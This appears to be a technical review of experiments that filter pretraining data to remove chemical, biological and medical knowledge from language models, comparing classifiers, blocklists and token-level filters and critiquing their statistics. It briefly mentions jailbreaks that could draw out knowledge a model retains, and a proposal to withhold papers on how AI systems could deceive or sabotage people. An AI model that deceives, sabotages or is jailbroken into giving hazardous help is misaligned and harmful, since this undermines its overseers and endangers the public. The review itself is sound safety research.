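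The classifier's test set came from WMDP and MMLU, the two benchmarks that Chen and colleagues later used to test the trained models. A classifier that scores well on this set is good at separating WMDP's subject matter from MMLU's. The filter may therefore lower WMDP scores more than it lowers dangerous knowledge in general.

The team also read samples of the pretraining documents that the classifier had flagged and found that they contained the kind of information it wanted to remove. This is informal evidence of good precision, but it provides no evidence about recall. Estimating recall would require reading documents that the classifier had let through.

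### Paired models and the relative score

Chen and colleagues trained their models in pairs, one on unfiltered text and the other on the same number of examples of filtered text, some of which replaced the removed documents. WMDP measured target knowledge. For general ability, the tests covered MMLU as a whole, MMLU's chemistry and biology questions (which the post calls natural science), prose, code and mathematics. On WMDP and MMLU, the model saw a few solved examples before each question, and its most probable answer counted. The relative score for these tests is

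relative score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance),

where chance is 25%. A score of 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing, and a score above 1 means that it beats the unfiltered model.

Subtracting chance is reasonable if a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

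k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

The 0.75 cancels when one model's k is divided by the other's, so the relative score is the ratio of the two models' knowledge. This interpretation is approximate because real models also have partial knowledge that lets them rule out a choice or two.

For prose and code, Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which falls as a model improves. They turned it round so that higher scores are better:

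relative score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering).

If filtering raises perplexity by 3%, the score is 0.97. This is not comparable with a score of 0.67 on WMDP, because a small drop in the perplexity score can represent a large loss of training compute. A 3% rise in perplexity is a rise in loss of about 0.03. For a model with a loss of 2, and with loss proportional to compute to the power of −0.05 (both figures chosen for illustration), that is equivalent to wasting about a quarter of the training compute. A curve for prose or code would therefore have to be very flat to show that the filter does little harm to performance on that kind of text.

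### The result at a threshold of 0.939

Chen and colleagues selected a threshold of 0.939 and reported its effect on WMDP in numbers. Accuracy was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, each with an uncertainty of ±0.4 points. The relative score is therefore

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The post's summary reports this as a 33% reduction, which is 2.9 percentage points in absolute terms. If the models guessed at random whenever they lacked the answer, the unfiltered model answered 11.6% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model answered 7.7%.

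The drop is probably real. If ±0.4 is a standard error and the two models' errors are independent, the difference is 2.9 ± 0.6 points, about five standard errors from zero. The size of the relative reduction is much less certain, because dividing by a margin of only 8.7 points magnifies small errors. On the same assumptions, its 95% interval runs from about 22% to 44%. Chen and colleagues don't explain what the ±0.4 covers, and if it leaves out variation between training runs, the interval would be wider. If they chose this threshold from several because of its results on these same tests, the reported trade-off is likely to be slightly too favorable, since the best-looking point on a noisy curve is usually partly due to luck. Training a new pair of models at 0.939 would show the size of this effect.

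The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so even a perfect filter could not have lowered its accuracy by more than that. Some of those points may come from questions that a model can answer from the choices alone, which a weapons filter would not prevent. If, hypothetically, such questions accounted for 3 of the 8.7 points, the filter's 2.9-point reduction would be about half of the 5.7 points that reflect real knowledge. Cloze evaluations could settle this, but Chen and colleagues report none.

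A low starting point also makes it risky to extrapolate to stronger models. An unfiltered model with 60% accuracy is 35 points above chance, and cutting that margin by a third would lower its accuracy to about 48%. But the experiment does not show that the reduction would still be one third. A more capable model might learn more from the residual content or work out some answers from ordinary science.

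### Three filters compared across thresholds

Before choosing the fine-tuned classifier, Chen and colleagues compared it with two extended versions. One added named-entity matching, which ran in parallel and could flag more documents. The other was a multistage filter that ran the prompted classifier after the fine-tuned one. For each filter, the team plotted relative WMDP score against relative natural science score, with one point per threshold.

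Adding the named entities did not consistently improve the trade-off. Chen and colleagues say this is likely because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the harmful documents containing those names.

The multistage filter did worse than the other two. It left target knowledge slightly higher than in the unfiltered model, even though its second step was the classifier with the best F1. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they used to measure F1. They add that harmfulness may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from labelled examples.

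Both explanations are plausible, and the design of multistage filters makes such errors serious. The second classifier normally receives only the documents the first has flagged, so it can only clear documents. If it detects dangerous text in exam answers but misses it in patents or scanned manuals, it returns those patents and manuals to the corpus, and the filter has little effect.

That explains why the filter might not work, but not why the filtered model would score higher than the unfiltered one. The increase could easily be chance. With two accuracies near 33.7%, each uncertain by 0.4 points, the relative score is uncertain by about 0.065, so a score of 1.05 would be little evidence of a real increase. The replacement documents might also have contained something useful for WMDP.

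A developer who relied on F1 alone would have chosen the most expensive classifier and got the worst filter. The test set may be mostly to blame, since a difference of 0.02 on synthetic documents is not strong evidence that one classifier is better. A few hundred real documents labeled by experts would have been a much better basis for the choice. The failure also isn't evidence against multistage filters in general, because a second step with good recall on real documents could still improve precision.

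### The effect on general ability

When Chen and colleagues filtered with the fine-tuned classifier alone, they found no apparent harm to performance on prose, code, MMLU or natural science across the thresholds they plotted. At a threshold of 0.939, scores did not drop significantly on any of the five tests of general ability.

The mathematics results were noisier: filtering lowered the score at some thresholds and raised it at others. Lowering the threshold removes everything a higher threshold would remove and more, so real damage should normally grow as the threshold falls. The uneven results are more likely to reflect differences between training runs, or a test with few questions. Chance variation of this size could also hide a small loss on the other tests, unless they are much more stable.

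A filter that is too strict harms chemistry and biology most. A paper on pesticides or vaccine production, for example, shares much of its vocabulary with text about chemical or biological weapons. Chen and colleagues noticed this harm in their experiments, so they used natural science to compare the three filters.

This warning seems to conflict with the finding that the chosen filter left natural science intact. Both can be true if the damage begins only at very strict settings, or if the other filters caused most of it. In either case, the post does not give enough information to work out how far 0.939 is from the point where the damage begins.

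### What the experiment leaves open

Chen and colleagues give only raw thresholds and omit the share of text removed, which is the most important missing figure. If the filter removed 0.1% of the corpus, a one-third reduction in the margin over chance would be impressive, and a stricter setting might achieve much more. If it removed 5%, the filter would look much less efficient. Without this number, readers can't plot the results on the same axis as the toxicity sweeps or compare how much text the filters remove.

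The post calls the model medium-sized but gives no parameter count, which matters because filtering may work differently in larger models. The post also doesn't break down the WMDP result by type of weapon, so the overall drop of 2.9 points could come from a large effect on biology and none on chemistry, or the reverse.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether a user could restore the missing knowledge by supplying documents in the prompt, and they left resistance to fine-tuning to future work. O'Brien and colleagues were testing resistance to fine-tuning at about the same time. For a company that does not release its model's parameters, the more immediate danger is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's training to refuse. Conditional training keeps the harmful text but labels it with special tokens, so that developers can steer the model away from it later. Chen and colleagues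 prefer filtering because a model trained this way still learns the content, and a jailbreak might bring it out.

The post also proposes filtering out research papers that describe how AI systems could deceive people or sabotage their work. A model not trained on such papers might be worse at deception and sabotage and less inclined to attempt them. The post includes no experiment on this.

### Filters in released models

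Chen and colleagues worked with experimental models and did not report whether Anthropic uses the filter in its products. OpenAI disclosed more that month about its two open-weight gpt-oss models. In their model card, *gpt-oss*, it reports that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

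Wallace and colleagues then tested the effect of this cut by comparing the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model without the same cut. The two models did about equally well on general science and mathematics tests. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not count as ignorance, and gave them biology tests related to weapons risk. If the cut had removed much knowledge, gpt-oss should have fallen behind, but it performed about as well as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering had produced no "easy wins".

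In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of online posts, O'Brien, who was first author of *Deep Ignorance*, found OpenAI's negative result hard to reconcile with the positive results from Anthropic and his own team. But OpenAI tested something much weaker than a classifier-based filter. It halved a dataset, and most facts appear in more than one document. If a fact appeared in five documents and OpenAI dropped half of all documents at random, the chance of losing all five was 1 in 32. A filter that removes the highest-scoring documents is meant to remove all five.

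The comparison also involved only two models, which may have differed in many ways besides the biology data. It did not isolate the effect of the CBRN filters, because o4-mini and gpt-oss differed in whether the biology data was halved but may have had the same filters. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that reducing the amount of biology text has little effect, but almost no evidence about threshold-based filtering.

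Outside researchers have little other information to work from. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright.

The training data descriptions that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 are less specific about weapons than the gpt-oss card and give no thresholds or measured effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's data cleaning methods without specifying what the classifiers detect. Anthropic uses the same wording for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on its transparency site.

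Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The protections it lists against this risk, such as classifiers that monitor conversations and security against model theft, all apply to the finished model. Its assessment is hard to reconcile with a thorough pretraining filter, but consistent with one as mild as the filter at 0.939, which left two thirds of the margin over chance. In a separate post on controlling dual-use knowledge, Anthropic acknowledges that refusals and output classifiers leave the knowledge in the model, and describes its pretraining filter as something it explored in earlier work.

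OpenAI describes its training data for GPT-6 Astra in similarly general terms. The data section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) specifies only one purpose of filtering, to reduce personal information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the European Union's AI Act, describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety". To keep out illegal content, OpenAI may use keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal ones. Most scientific text about pathogens is legal, so these measures would not necessarily affect it.

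According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI's filters removed duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but the company left detection tailored to individual harms for future models. Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions of a test of practical virology, where human experts scored 21.1%. A weapons filter would have mattered more for an open-weight model like Beam than for one that runs only on its developer's servers.

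## The Deep Ignorance models and their biothreat filters

O'Brien and colleagues published how much text most of their biothreat filters removed, which Anthropic and OpenAI have not done for their weapons filters. They also released the trained models so that others could test them. Their paper came out in August 2025, and a revised version appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The filters target the subjects of WMDP's biology questions, which include virology, gene delivery and the history of bioterrorism.

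Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens in two phases. The first phase used 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a collection of about 410 million English web documents already selected for quality. The second phase, annealing, added 50 billion tokens, half of them from new DCLM pages. The rest were mainly from academic papers (23% of the annealing tokens), examples of instructions with answers (17%) and Wikipedia (7%).

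O'Brien and colleagues included a lot of science data in annealing so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP's biology questions and the filters would have knowledge to prevent a model from learning. The unfiltered model scored 52.8%, almost 28 points above chance. Anthropic's unfiltered model was less than 9 points above chance on WMDP, so the same relative effect is much easier to detect in the Deep Ignorance models.

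### How the filter selects documents

The filter has two stages, a blocklist and a classifier. Both rely on papers that WMDP's creators had collected, 24,453 on the target subjects and 66,360 on general biology. The creators had used some of the papers on the target subjects to write WMDP's questions.

To build the blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the target papers and then check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. A term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in target papers. This left 6,178 terms, many from ordinary biology, such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". The filter keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms and passes the others to the classifier.

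On a test set of labelled papers and rewritten versions of them, the blocklist had 98% recall and 58% precision. With web pages added to the test set, recall was still 98% but precision fell to 44%. Neither test gives a good estimate of recall on the web. The blocklist's terms came from the same collection as most of the target documents in the test, and the blocklist had already flagged all the added web pages. The added pages therefore couldn't include any that explained a target subject in plain language with fewer than two listed terms.

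The labels on those web pages allow a rough estimate of the blocklist's precision. Llama labeled about 75,000 DCLM pages that the blocklist flagged and assigned 8,538 of them (11%) to the target subject. If the sample is representative, the blocklist alone removes almost eight harmless pages for every page on target. The target pages it catches would then make up about 1% of the corpus (8.42% × 11.4% ≈ 0.96%). Llama was instructed to count borderline documents as on target, so the true precision may be lower.

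The classifier is meant to return harmless documents to the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classification, on 198,184 documents, including the labelled papers and most of the labelled web pages. They also added papers that a Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because a classifier trained only on journal papers may miss the same facts in other formats. The classifier splits long documents into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold, so long documents have more chances to be flagged.

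Chen and colleagues' multistage filter had a similar structure but failed. The second stage may have worked better here because its training data included tens of thousands of real web pages that the first stage had flagged, the kind of text it had to classify.

### What filtering costs

O'Brien and colleagues estimate the compute for one training run as

8.32 × parameters × tokens = 8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations.

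The multiplier is higher than the usual 6 because these runs repeated some calculations to save memory. Building the two-stage filter and applying it to both phases took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the training compute. About half of that went to generating the rewritten papers. Running the classifier over the corpus took about 0.25% of the training compute. Using the classifier only in annealing reduces the total to 0.61%.

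The overhead is higher when measured in hardware time. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the 15,600 needed to train a model. Some of that time may have gone to the blocklist search, which runs on ordinary processors, and the small classifier may have used the large GPUs inefficiently. Whatever the reason, 0.83% understates the cost for a developer who rents hardware by the hour.

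The compute used for filtering matters less for a sweep or a larger model. A developer can save each document's score and apply any threshold later, so the whole sweep needs only one filtering run. Filtering also takes the same amount of compute whatever the size of the model trained on the text.

### Strictness levels and model names

O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier at two thresholds and tried the blocklist without the classifier. The blocklist alone removes every flagged document, which is equivalent to setting the classifier's threshold to zero, so the three settings amount to a small threshold sweep.

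| Filter setting | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |
| Classifier at 0.0105 | Not reported | 4.96% |
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |

The missing figure must be between 0.94% and 8.42%, because lowering the threshold cannot reduce the amount removed and the classifier processes only what the blocklist has flagged.

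O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the annealing documents. They did little further tuning, to avoid fitting the filter too closely to their tests. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, the filter would remove documents with as little as a 1% chance of containing the targeted content. The removed documents include a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Translation exercises were another likely source of mistakes, because the classifier had trained only on English.

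The paper's names for the models are confusing. "Strong filter" means the blocklist alone in both phases. In the main text, "weak filter" means a hybrid that uses the blocklist alone in pretraining and the classifier at 0.0105 in annealing. In the list of released models, "weak filter" also refers to a model filtered at 0.0105 in both phases. The names below give the pretraining filter followed by the annealing filter, so the hybrid is blocklist/0.0105.

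### Shortcuts in the WMDP questions

A model can answer many WMDP questions without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, which is higher than either filtered model scores in the paper's main experiments. This makes the filtered models' scores on the full test hard to interpret.

To find the questions most open to such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the answer choices without the questions. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice the rate of blind guessing. All three chose the correct answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions, and the researchers classified these 405 as shortcut questions. The other 868 form the "robust" set.

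| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| blocklist/0.0105 | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| blocklist/blocklist | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The robust questions are still not free of shortcuts, because a question stayed in the set if even one of the three models got it wrong. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, chose correctly on 54.67% of all questions. Without the 405 shortcut questions, its score is

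(0.5467 × 1,273 − 405) / 868 ≈ 33.5%.

The other two models score about 29% and 27%. Llama 3.3 70B is much larger than the filtered models and may be better at exploiting hints, but its result shows that a 34% score on robust questions need not reflect any knowledge of the subject beyond what the answer choices give away.

The correction may also have removed questions that do test knowledge. Filtering lowered scores on the shortcut questions by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 points on the robust ones. If models needed only tricks such as choosing the longest answer, removing biology papers should have made little difference. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for auditing multiple-choice tests, offers a possible explanation, which is that a model shown only the choices can often infer the question and then answer it, using some knowledge. On one benchmark, the estimated share of questions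 with shortcuts fell from 83% to 6% once the audit allowed for such cases.

The cloze evaluation avoids the problem by hiding the choices. O'Brien and colleagues adjusted each answer's probability for length. They also removed 197 questions that make no sense without the choices, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, leaving 1,076.

A model can look much stronger in one format than in the other. Gemma-3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, scored 52.4% on the robust multiple-choice questions, 9 points more than the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model. On the cloze questions, both scored about 36%. Gemma may be better at using the answer choices, in which case much of its lead has little to do with its knowledge.

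Filtering could also have lowered multiple-choice scores by removing biology exams, making the models less familiar with the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and blocklist/0.0105 models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after using the blocklist to remove any on the target subject. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust questions and stayed just under 10 points apart, so unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to explain the gap.

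### Target knowledge under each filter

An appendix to the paper compares all four combinations of the blocklist and the 0.0105 classifier but omits the 0.5/0.5 model, which O'Brien and colleagues released with the others. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, reports that model's scores in the online model card *deep ignorance unfiltered*.

| Model | Robust multiple-choice | Cloze | Target average | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
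|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 44.92% | 47.08% | 56.05% |
| 0.5/0.5 | 38.02% | 29.37% | 33.70% | 44.13% | 46.85% | 55.83% |
| 0.0105/0.0105 | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 43.91% | 51.81% | 57.37% |
| 0.0105/blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 43.16% | 48.86% | 56.22% |
| blocklist/0.0105 | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 44.82% | 54.05% | 57.88% |
| blocklist/blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 43.21% | 47.29% | 55.53% |

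The target average is the mean of the multiple-choice and cloze scores. The general average also includes PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of everyday reasoning on which all six models score within about 3 points of one another.

Every filter reduced target knowledge by far more than chance could explain. Counting only the error from the limited number of questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points for each multiple-choice score and about 1.4 points for each cloze score. The blocklist/blocklist model scored 7.6 points below the unfiltered model on multiple-choice, which is more than three standard errors of the difference, and 11.9 points below it on cloze, which is about six.

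O'Brien and colleagues also tried to draw out hidden knowledge by putting 16 solved questions in the prompt, or by searching for a string of characters that made correct answers more likely. The filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one, most clearly on the cloze questions. This makes it more likely that the filtered models lacked the knowledge rather than just failed to produce it.

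Circuit breaking also produced scores this low. This unlearning method disrupts a model's internal activations when it processes the target subject, and it reduced the unfiltered model's target average to 29.3%. A version with added adversarial training reduced it to 25.9%, lower than any filter did. The argument for filtering is that it lasts much longer under fine-tuning, where circuit breaking fails quickly. However, filtering does not stop a model from using target information that a user puts in the prompt.

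The model card also includes pre-annealing scores for three of the models. The target average was 37.2% without a filter, 29.1% with the classifier at 0.0105 and 29.5% with the blocklist. Most of the filters' effect was therefore present after the first 500 billion tokens. Annealing then raised the unfiltered model's score by 2.5 points and the filtered models' scores by 0.4 to 1.9 points, depending on the combination.

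### What the omitted model adds to the curve

The omitted 0.5/0.5 model has a target average of 33.7%, between the unfiltered model's higher average and the 30% or 31% of the other filtered models. Without it, the results don't show how strict a filter must be to bring the average down from the unfiltered level to that of the other filtered models.

A mild filter accounts for most of the effect. Removing 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents lowered the target average by 6.0 points, which is 61% of the 9.8-point reduction from the blocklist alone. Lowering the threshold to 0.0105 in both phases lowered the average by another 3.2 points. Using the blocklist alone lowered it by only 0.6 more, although this nearly doubled the share of annealing documents removed. A good filter should produce this steep drop followed by a levelling off, which the toxicity sweeps lacked.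 O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best against precise facts found in few documents, and less well against general tendencies such as rudeness.

The 0.5/0.5 model's results also give some idea of how much residual content matters. Its cloze score was 4.4 points above chance, against 11.3 for the unfiltered model, a relative score of about 0.39. The filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, almost exactly the share that Llama's labels suggest was on target. Either the filter and Llama labeled many documents differently, or the model still learned a good deal from documents that neither flagged. A list of the documents that the classifier scored between 0.0105 and 0.5 would help settle this, but the removed text is not public.

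On the robust multiple-choice questions, the 0.5/0.5 model had a relative score of 0.72, close to the 0.67 that Chen and colleagues reported at their threshold of 0.939. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the classifiers, questions and models all differed. Neither filter came close to removing all the measurable knowledge.

The levelling off is less certain than the drop. It depends on differences of a few points between single training runs, and the cloze scores cannot fall much further because all four models with stricter filters are already within about 1.8 points of chance. A stricter filter might therefore remove more knowledge without changing the score.

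### Why the two question formats rank the filters differently

The four models in the paper's appendix rank in almost opposite orders when their target knowledge is tested with multiple-choice and cloze questions. The hybrid blocklist/0.0105 model scores lowest on the multiple-choice test, at 33.99%, and highest on the cloze test, at 26.77%. The 0.0105/blocklist model has the highest multiple-choice score and the second-lowest cloze score. Averaging the two formats gives the four models nearly identical scores, which hides this disagreement.

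One possible explanation is the annealing text. The two models that used only the blocklist in annealing did best on cloze and worst on multiple-choice (lower scores are better on both). The classifier returns ordinary biology papers to the corpus, which may help a model recognise a technical answer as plausible in the cloze test. But those papers should also help it eliminate wrong choices in the multiple-choice test, yet the two models annealed without them scored higher there.

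Chance is a simpler explanation for the differences. The four models' scores span 2.8 points on multiple-choice and 2.3 on cloze, both less than twice the standard error of a single score. They are too close to establish the paper's conclusion that using the blocklist alone in pretraining suppresses target knowledge slightly better than the two-stage filter. A developer could reasonably treat the four as equally effective against target knowledge and choose among them by their effect on everything else.

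### General ability and differences between runs

General averages range from 55.53% to 57.88%, with the unfiltered model at 56.05%. O'Brien and colleagues' summary of the project describes the hybrid blocklist/0.0105 model as the most effective, partly because it kept its MMLU score and improved on some other tests. It has the highest general average, but almost all of its advantage comes from LAMBADA, where it scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered model. Without LAMBADA, all six models average between 58.3% and 59.2%.

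LAMBADA is an unreliable basis for choosing a filter. The paper reports two scores for the unfiltered model, 47.08% in one table and 51.87% in another, and the second would reduce the hybrid's lead from 7 points to about 2. Annealing by itself lowered the unfiltered model's score from 63.0% to 47.1%, and fine-tuning on multiple-choice documents raised it back to 61.6%. When the score changes this much with the last few billion training tokens, a 7-point difference can easily have little to do with removing biothreat text.

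MMLU scores are steadier, but they also vary between runs. Before annealing, the model filtered with the blocklist scored 43.5% and the one filtered at 0.0105 scored 41.0%. The blocklist removes everything that the classifier removes and more, so if filtering damaged MMLU performance, the blocklist model should have scored lower. It scored 2.4 points higher, which suggests that variation between runs can be larger than the 1.7 points that the finished blocklist/blocklist model lost on MMLU. O'Brien and colleagues did not repeat any pretraining run with a different seed.

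The small MMLU loss could still be real. Both models that used only the blocklist in annealing scored about 43.2%, while the other three filtered models scored between 43.9% and 44.8%. The most likely cause is a difference in the amount of science text. The blocklist alone removes every document it flags, whereas adding the classifier allows flagged documents that it clears to replace the removed ones. Comparing the two settings therefore measures the effect of the replacement text as well as the filter. A further model could separate these effects by using the classifier in annealing and replacing the removed documents with ordinary web pages.

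Repeated text is probably a smaller problem. If the removed pretraining documents were of average length, the blocklist left about 458 billion of the 500 billion tokens, and the model trained on about 42 billion of them a second time. Any loss from this repetition should have shown up across all subjects, but PIQA and HellaSwag scores barely changed. The blocklist-filtered model did slightly better than the unfiltered one on both tests before annealing.

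The effect on knowledge of harmless biology is harder to judge. The blocklist removed about 8.3 million annealing documents (9.36%), most of them academic papers. If all of them were, the filter removed 27% of the academic papers in the annealing mixture. A broad test score would barely change even if biology knowledge suffered. Four of MMLU's 57 topics concern biology or related medicine, so a loss of 10 points in each would lower an equally weighted average by only 0.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also scored high-school and college biology separately from the 53 topics outside those four, and their claim of no apparent net loss covers only abilities outside biology.

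Deep Ignorance suggests that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much, since removing almost a tenth of the documents did so little harm. Its results support this for most subjects. The evidence is weaker for virology and vaccine research, where a model needs many of the papers that the blocklist removes, and where student exam questions are a poor test of research knowledge.

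Some of that loss may be avoidable, because target knowledge seems to be concentrated in a small part of each paper. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for tracing a model's abilities to its training data, fine-tuned the blocklist/blocklist model mostly on WMDP's target papers and estimated how much each token helped it answer the robust questions. Retraining the model without the most helpful 10% of tokens raised its loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was left out. A filter that could find such tokens before pretraining could keep the rest of each paper.

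## Filtering medical text by token and by document

A document filter keeps or deletes whole pages, even when the target knowledge takes up only a few sentences. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford published a threshold sweep of a filter that works on single tokens and compared it with a sweep of a document filter. Both filters targeted medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and were meant to leave biology intact. All the models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value, because even the largest models had done badly on medical tests after training on less selective web text, which would have left a filter with little knowledge to remove.

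Rathi and Radford defined medicine mainly by the topics of three medical exams that they later used as tests. Their definition includes symptoms and treatments, medical devices, the drug industry, human physiology, neurology, virology and immunology. It excludes psychiatry, epidemiology, health policy, pregnancy, and non-medical genetics and biochemistry. A filter built on this definition is well suited to lowering scores on those exams. The experiment also can't show whether a filter could remove medical knowledge while keeping virology or immunology, because both count as target knowledge.

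### Labelling single tokens

Documents are fairly easy to label because a language model can read a page and judge its subject. Rathi and Radford used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for this. Tokens are harder to label because their meaning depends on the sentence. "Virus", for instance, can belong to medicine or to computer security.

To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks down another model's internal activations into features, only a few of which are active on any given token. Many features correspond to a recognisable theme. Their autoencoder has about 16,000 features and was built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which descriptions were medical. After Rathi and Radford discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained. Medical features in this autoencoder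 range from general health information to research on a single drug.

A token was first labelled medical if at least two medical features were active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. The label then spread to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and kept spreading until no more tokens qualified. In the phrase "insert the catheter", "catheter" might qualify by itself and the label then spread to the other two words. Requiring two features in the first step helps exclude biochemistry terms that activate only a general health feature. Rathi and Radford chose these rules mostly by inspecting the results, and they acknowledge that the labels still contain systematic errors.

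Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a smaller classifier. It contains two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. A linear classifier turns their combined activations into a medical score. With 224 million parameters in each language model, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on test pages from FineWeb-Edu. ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for their biothreat filter, scored 0.812 on this test without fine-tuning.

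### Why the two F1 scores are not comparable

Rathi and Radford built the document classifier on the same pair of language models, and it reached an F1 of 0.941. Scoring above the token classifier's 0.894 doesn't make it the better filter, because its F1 measures agreement with Claude's judgement of whole pages, while the token classifier's measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels for single tokens. Those token labels are noisy, so a classifier that corrected some of their errors would lower its F1.

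Even a perfect document classifier would be imprecise at the token level. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but the autoencoder labelled only half of the tokens in those documents as medical. A perfect token filter would keep the other half.

F1 also depends on how common medical text is in the test set. Glarou and Jaggi adopted nearly the same definition of medicine and trained their own document classifier. Its F1 was only 0.78 on randomly sampled pages, although it ranked a medical page above a non-medical one 98% of the time. Most random pages are non-medical, which lowers precision and therefore F1.

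Rathi and Radford's token score may be higher because its test set was more balanced. They report an accuracy of 0.89 for the token classifier. An accuracy this close to the F1 implies that about half of the test tokens were medical. If medical tokens made up, for illustration, 15% of the corpus, the same error rates would give a precision of just under 60%.

### Masking the loss and replacing the token

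Once the classifier has flagged a token, there are two ways to filter it. Loss masking leaves the token in the text but excludes it from the training objective, which becomes

training loss = −Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it), summed only over tokens not flagged as medical.

The model is therefore not trained to predict medical tokens, but they remain in its input. If a page contains the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and closed the window", and the classifier flags "inserted the catheter", the model is not trained to predict those three words but still uses them to predict "and closed the window". Training can still change how the model represents "catheter" if that helps it predict the words that follow.

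Token removal masks the loss and also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. In this example, the model would see three placeholders between "The nurse" and "and closed the window". It can't learn anything about catheters from the sentence, but it has to predict the rest of the text without the missing words. Loss masking alone keeps the context intact, but the model may still learn some medical content.

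### The sweep from 3% to 50% of tokens

For the sweep, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on text filtered at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's loss on medical papers from PubMed and on biology papers from bioRxiv, a site where biologists post papers before peer review. Their plot shows medical loss against biology loss, with one point per model.

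Token filtering did better throughout the sweep. For any given medical loss, the token-filtered models had a lower biology loss than the document-filtered ones. Rathi and Radford give the results only as a plot and don't report repeated runs. Noise is unlikely to explain such a consistent advantage, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

One web page in the paper illustrates why token filtering has an advantage. The page describes genetically modified crops, including sweet potatoes engineered to produce vaccines against Norwalk virus and hepatitis B. Suppose the full page has 600 tokens, 60 of which are about the diseases and vaccines. A document filter can either delete all 600, including 540 that are largely about plant genetics, or keep the page and let the model train on the 60 medical tokens. A token filter can remove the 60 and keep the rest.

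Mixed pages like this are common. Rathi and Radford's token classifier found no medical tokens in about 23% of documents and more than 10% medical tokens in 37%. The remaining documents, about 40%, contained some medical tokens, but no more than 10%. A document filter could remove those tokens only by deleting a large amount of harmless text with them. Some of them must be classifier errors, however, since a 1% false positive rate would flag about ten tokens on a harmless page of 1,000.

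Rathi and Radford's loss measurement may also favour token filtering. They removed off-topic tokens from the test papers with the same autoencoder method that supplied the token classifier's labels, so the test concentrates on the tokens that this filter was trained to find. On the other hand, a masked token takes up space in a training sequence, and the model learns nothing from it. Unless the token-filtered models trained for longer, they learned from less text than the document-filtered models.

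### A second comparison with published numbers

Glarou and Jaggi repeated both kinds of filtering at four model sizes. Their document filter removed 20% of tokens. Their token filter, which used placeholders, removed 15% for the three smaller models and 20% for the largest. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

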